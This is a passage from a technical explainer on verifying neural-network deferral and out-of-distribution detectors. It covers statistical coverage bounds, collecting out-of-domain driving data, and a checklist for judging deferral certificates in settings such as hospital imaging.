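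This protection requires many test cases. Suppose there are 100 boxes, and 50 fresh test cases fall in each without an error. For 95% confidence in all the bounds together, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05%, which gives an upper limit of 14% on the error rate in each box. Pooling the same 5,000 cases gives a limit of 0.06%, but only for the mix of boxes in the sample. The test cases also have to be fresh, because a box drawn around correct decisions contains few errors by construction.

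### Data from outside the operating domain

A test of coverage needs cases in B, and an ordinary test set may contain hardly any. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, discuss how to obtain them. They start from four requirements for a system with an out-of-distribution detector:

- Every input that the detector accepts lies in the operating domain that people have specified.
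- When the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
- When the system is certain, its error rate is below a set limit.
- Every input that the detector accepts is one on which the network is certain.

The first and last requirements are claims that one set contains another, and engineers can check them independently. If B consists of everything outside the operating domain, the first requirement is that the system defers on all of B, so any case in B that the detector accepts is a counterexample. As with deferral queries, a detector that rejects everything satisfies all four requirements.

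Cheng, Wu and colleagues think these requirements are hard to prove formally and recommend statistical tests on data from actual use, such as a year of recordings from a fleet of cars. The recordings must include natural data from outside the operating domain, because only such data can reveal a wrongly accepted case. They suggest installing the sensors first as a driver-assistance feature, which owners will use in varied conditions. When the manufacturer later upgrades the cars to automated driving in a narrower domain, it will already have recordings from outside that domain.

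This plan suits conditions such as snow, which drivers meet anyway. Rarer conditions take much more data. If one case in 1,000 belongs to B, collecting 3,000 cases in B takes about 3 million recordings, which someone has to search for those cases. Conditions that nobody met during the year are missing from the data.

The choice of domain also affects whether a detector can work at all. If the domain is Munich, an image-based detector probably can't distinguish it from other German cities. Cheng, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend defining the domain by visible attributes such as weather or the features of pedestrians.

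### Judging a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate of deferral can check it by asking the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. *Which meaning of deferral does it use?* The answer determines B. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), for example, defines "out-of-distribution" by how well trained models perform on an input instead of where the input came from. Under that meaning, the network need not defer on an image from a new scanner that it classifies reliably. Experts must also be able to apply the meaning. A radiologist can judge whether a scan is too blurred to read, but not whether its probability density is below a threshold.

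2. *Who chose the region?* Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix the input domain and the acceptable failure rate before the developer runs any test. If the developer chose the region, ask whether the choice came before or after the verifier's results. A region chosen afterwards may simply be the place where the proof succeeded. The proof is still valid, but there is less reason to expect the region to match B.

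3. *Which data shaped it?* The region may come from documented sensor limits, a set of outlier images, a density model or recorded activations. Check any outlier set for objects from the known classes. Then confirm that none of the cases used to measure coverage also helped to draw the region.

4. *Is the proof vacuous?* A mistake in the constraints can leave the region empty, for example if x must be both above 0.6 and below 0.4. The verifier then returns "unsat" for any network. To rule this out, remove the output condition from the query and run it again, which should return "sat". Also look for real inputs that fall in the region, and for ordinary inputs on which the network acts. If the property depends on a confidence threshold, check that some input reaches the threshold.

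5. *How much of B does it cover?* Ask for the number of cases in B that the experts found, the number outside A, and the upper bounds on both the share of all inputs and the share of B. A certificate that reports "none in 3,000" without the number of cases in B can't answer this question.

6. *How often does the network defer needlessly?* In the hospital's sample it deferred on 147 of the 2,940 cases that it should have answered, or 5.0%. Of these, 90 lie inside A. Retraining can't remove them while the specification stays the same, because any network that satisfies it must defer on all 90. Retraining may reduce the other 57.

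7. *When does it expire?* The proof applies to one set of weights and one way of preparing the input, so a retrained network or a change in image scaling requires a new proof. The estimate of coverage also expires when the inputs change or the experts revise what they want deferred. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that safety claims are conditional on a defined operating domain, so someone has to notice when the system leaves it.

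Regular audits can help with the last question. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) treats a robot's violation of its guaranteed performance bound as evidence that the environment has changed. The same reasoning applies to deferral. Suppose a certificate put the share of cases in B outside A at no more than 0.1%, and a new sample of 3,000 cases contains 10 that are in B but outside A. If the bound still held, the probability of finding 10 or more would be at most about 0.1%. The hospital should then withdraw the estimate and take a new sample, but it can keep the proof over A if the weights and the input format are unchanged.
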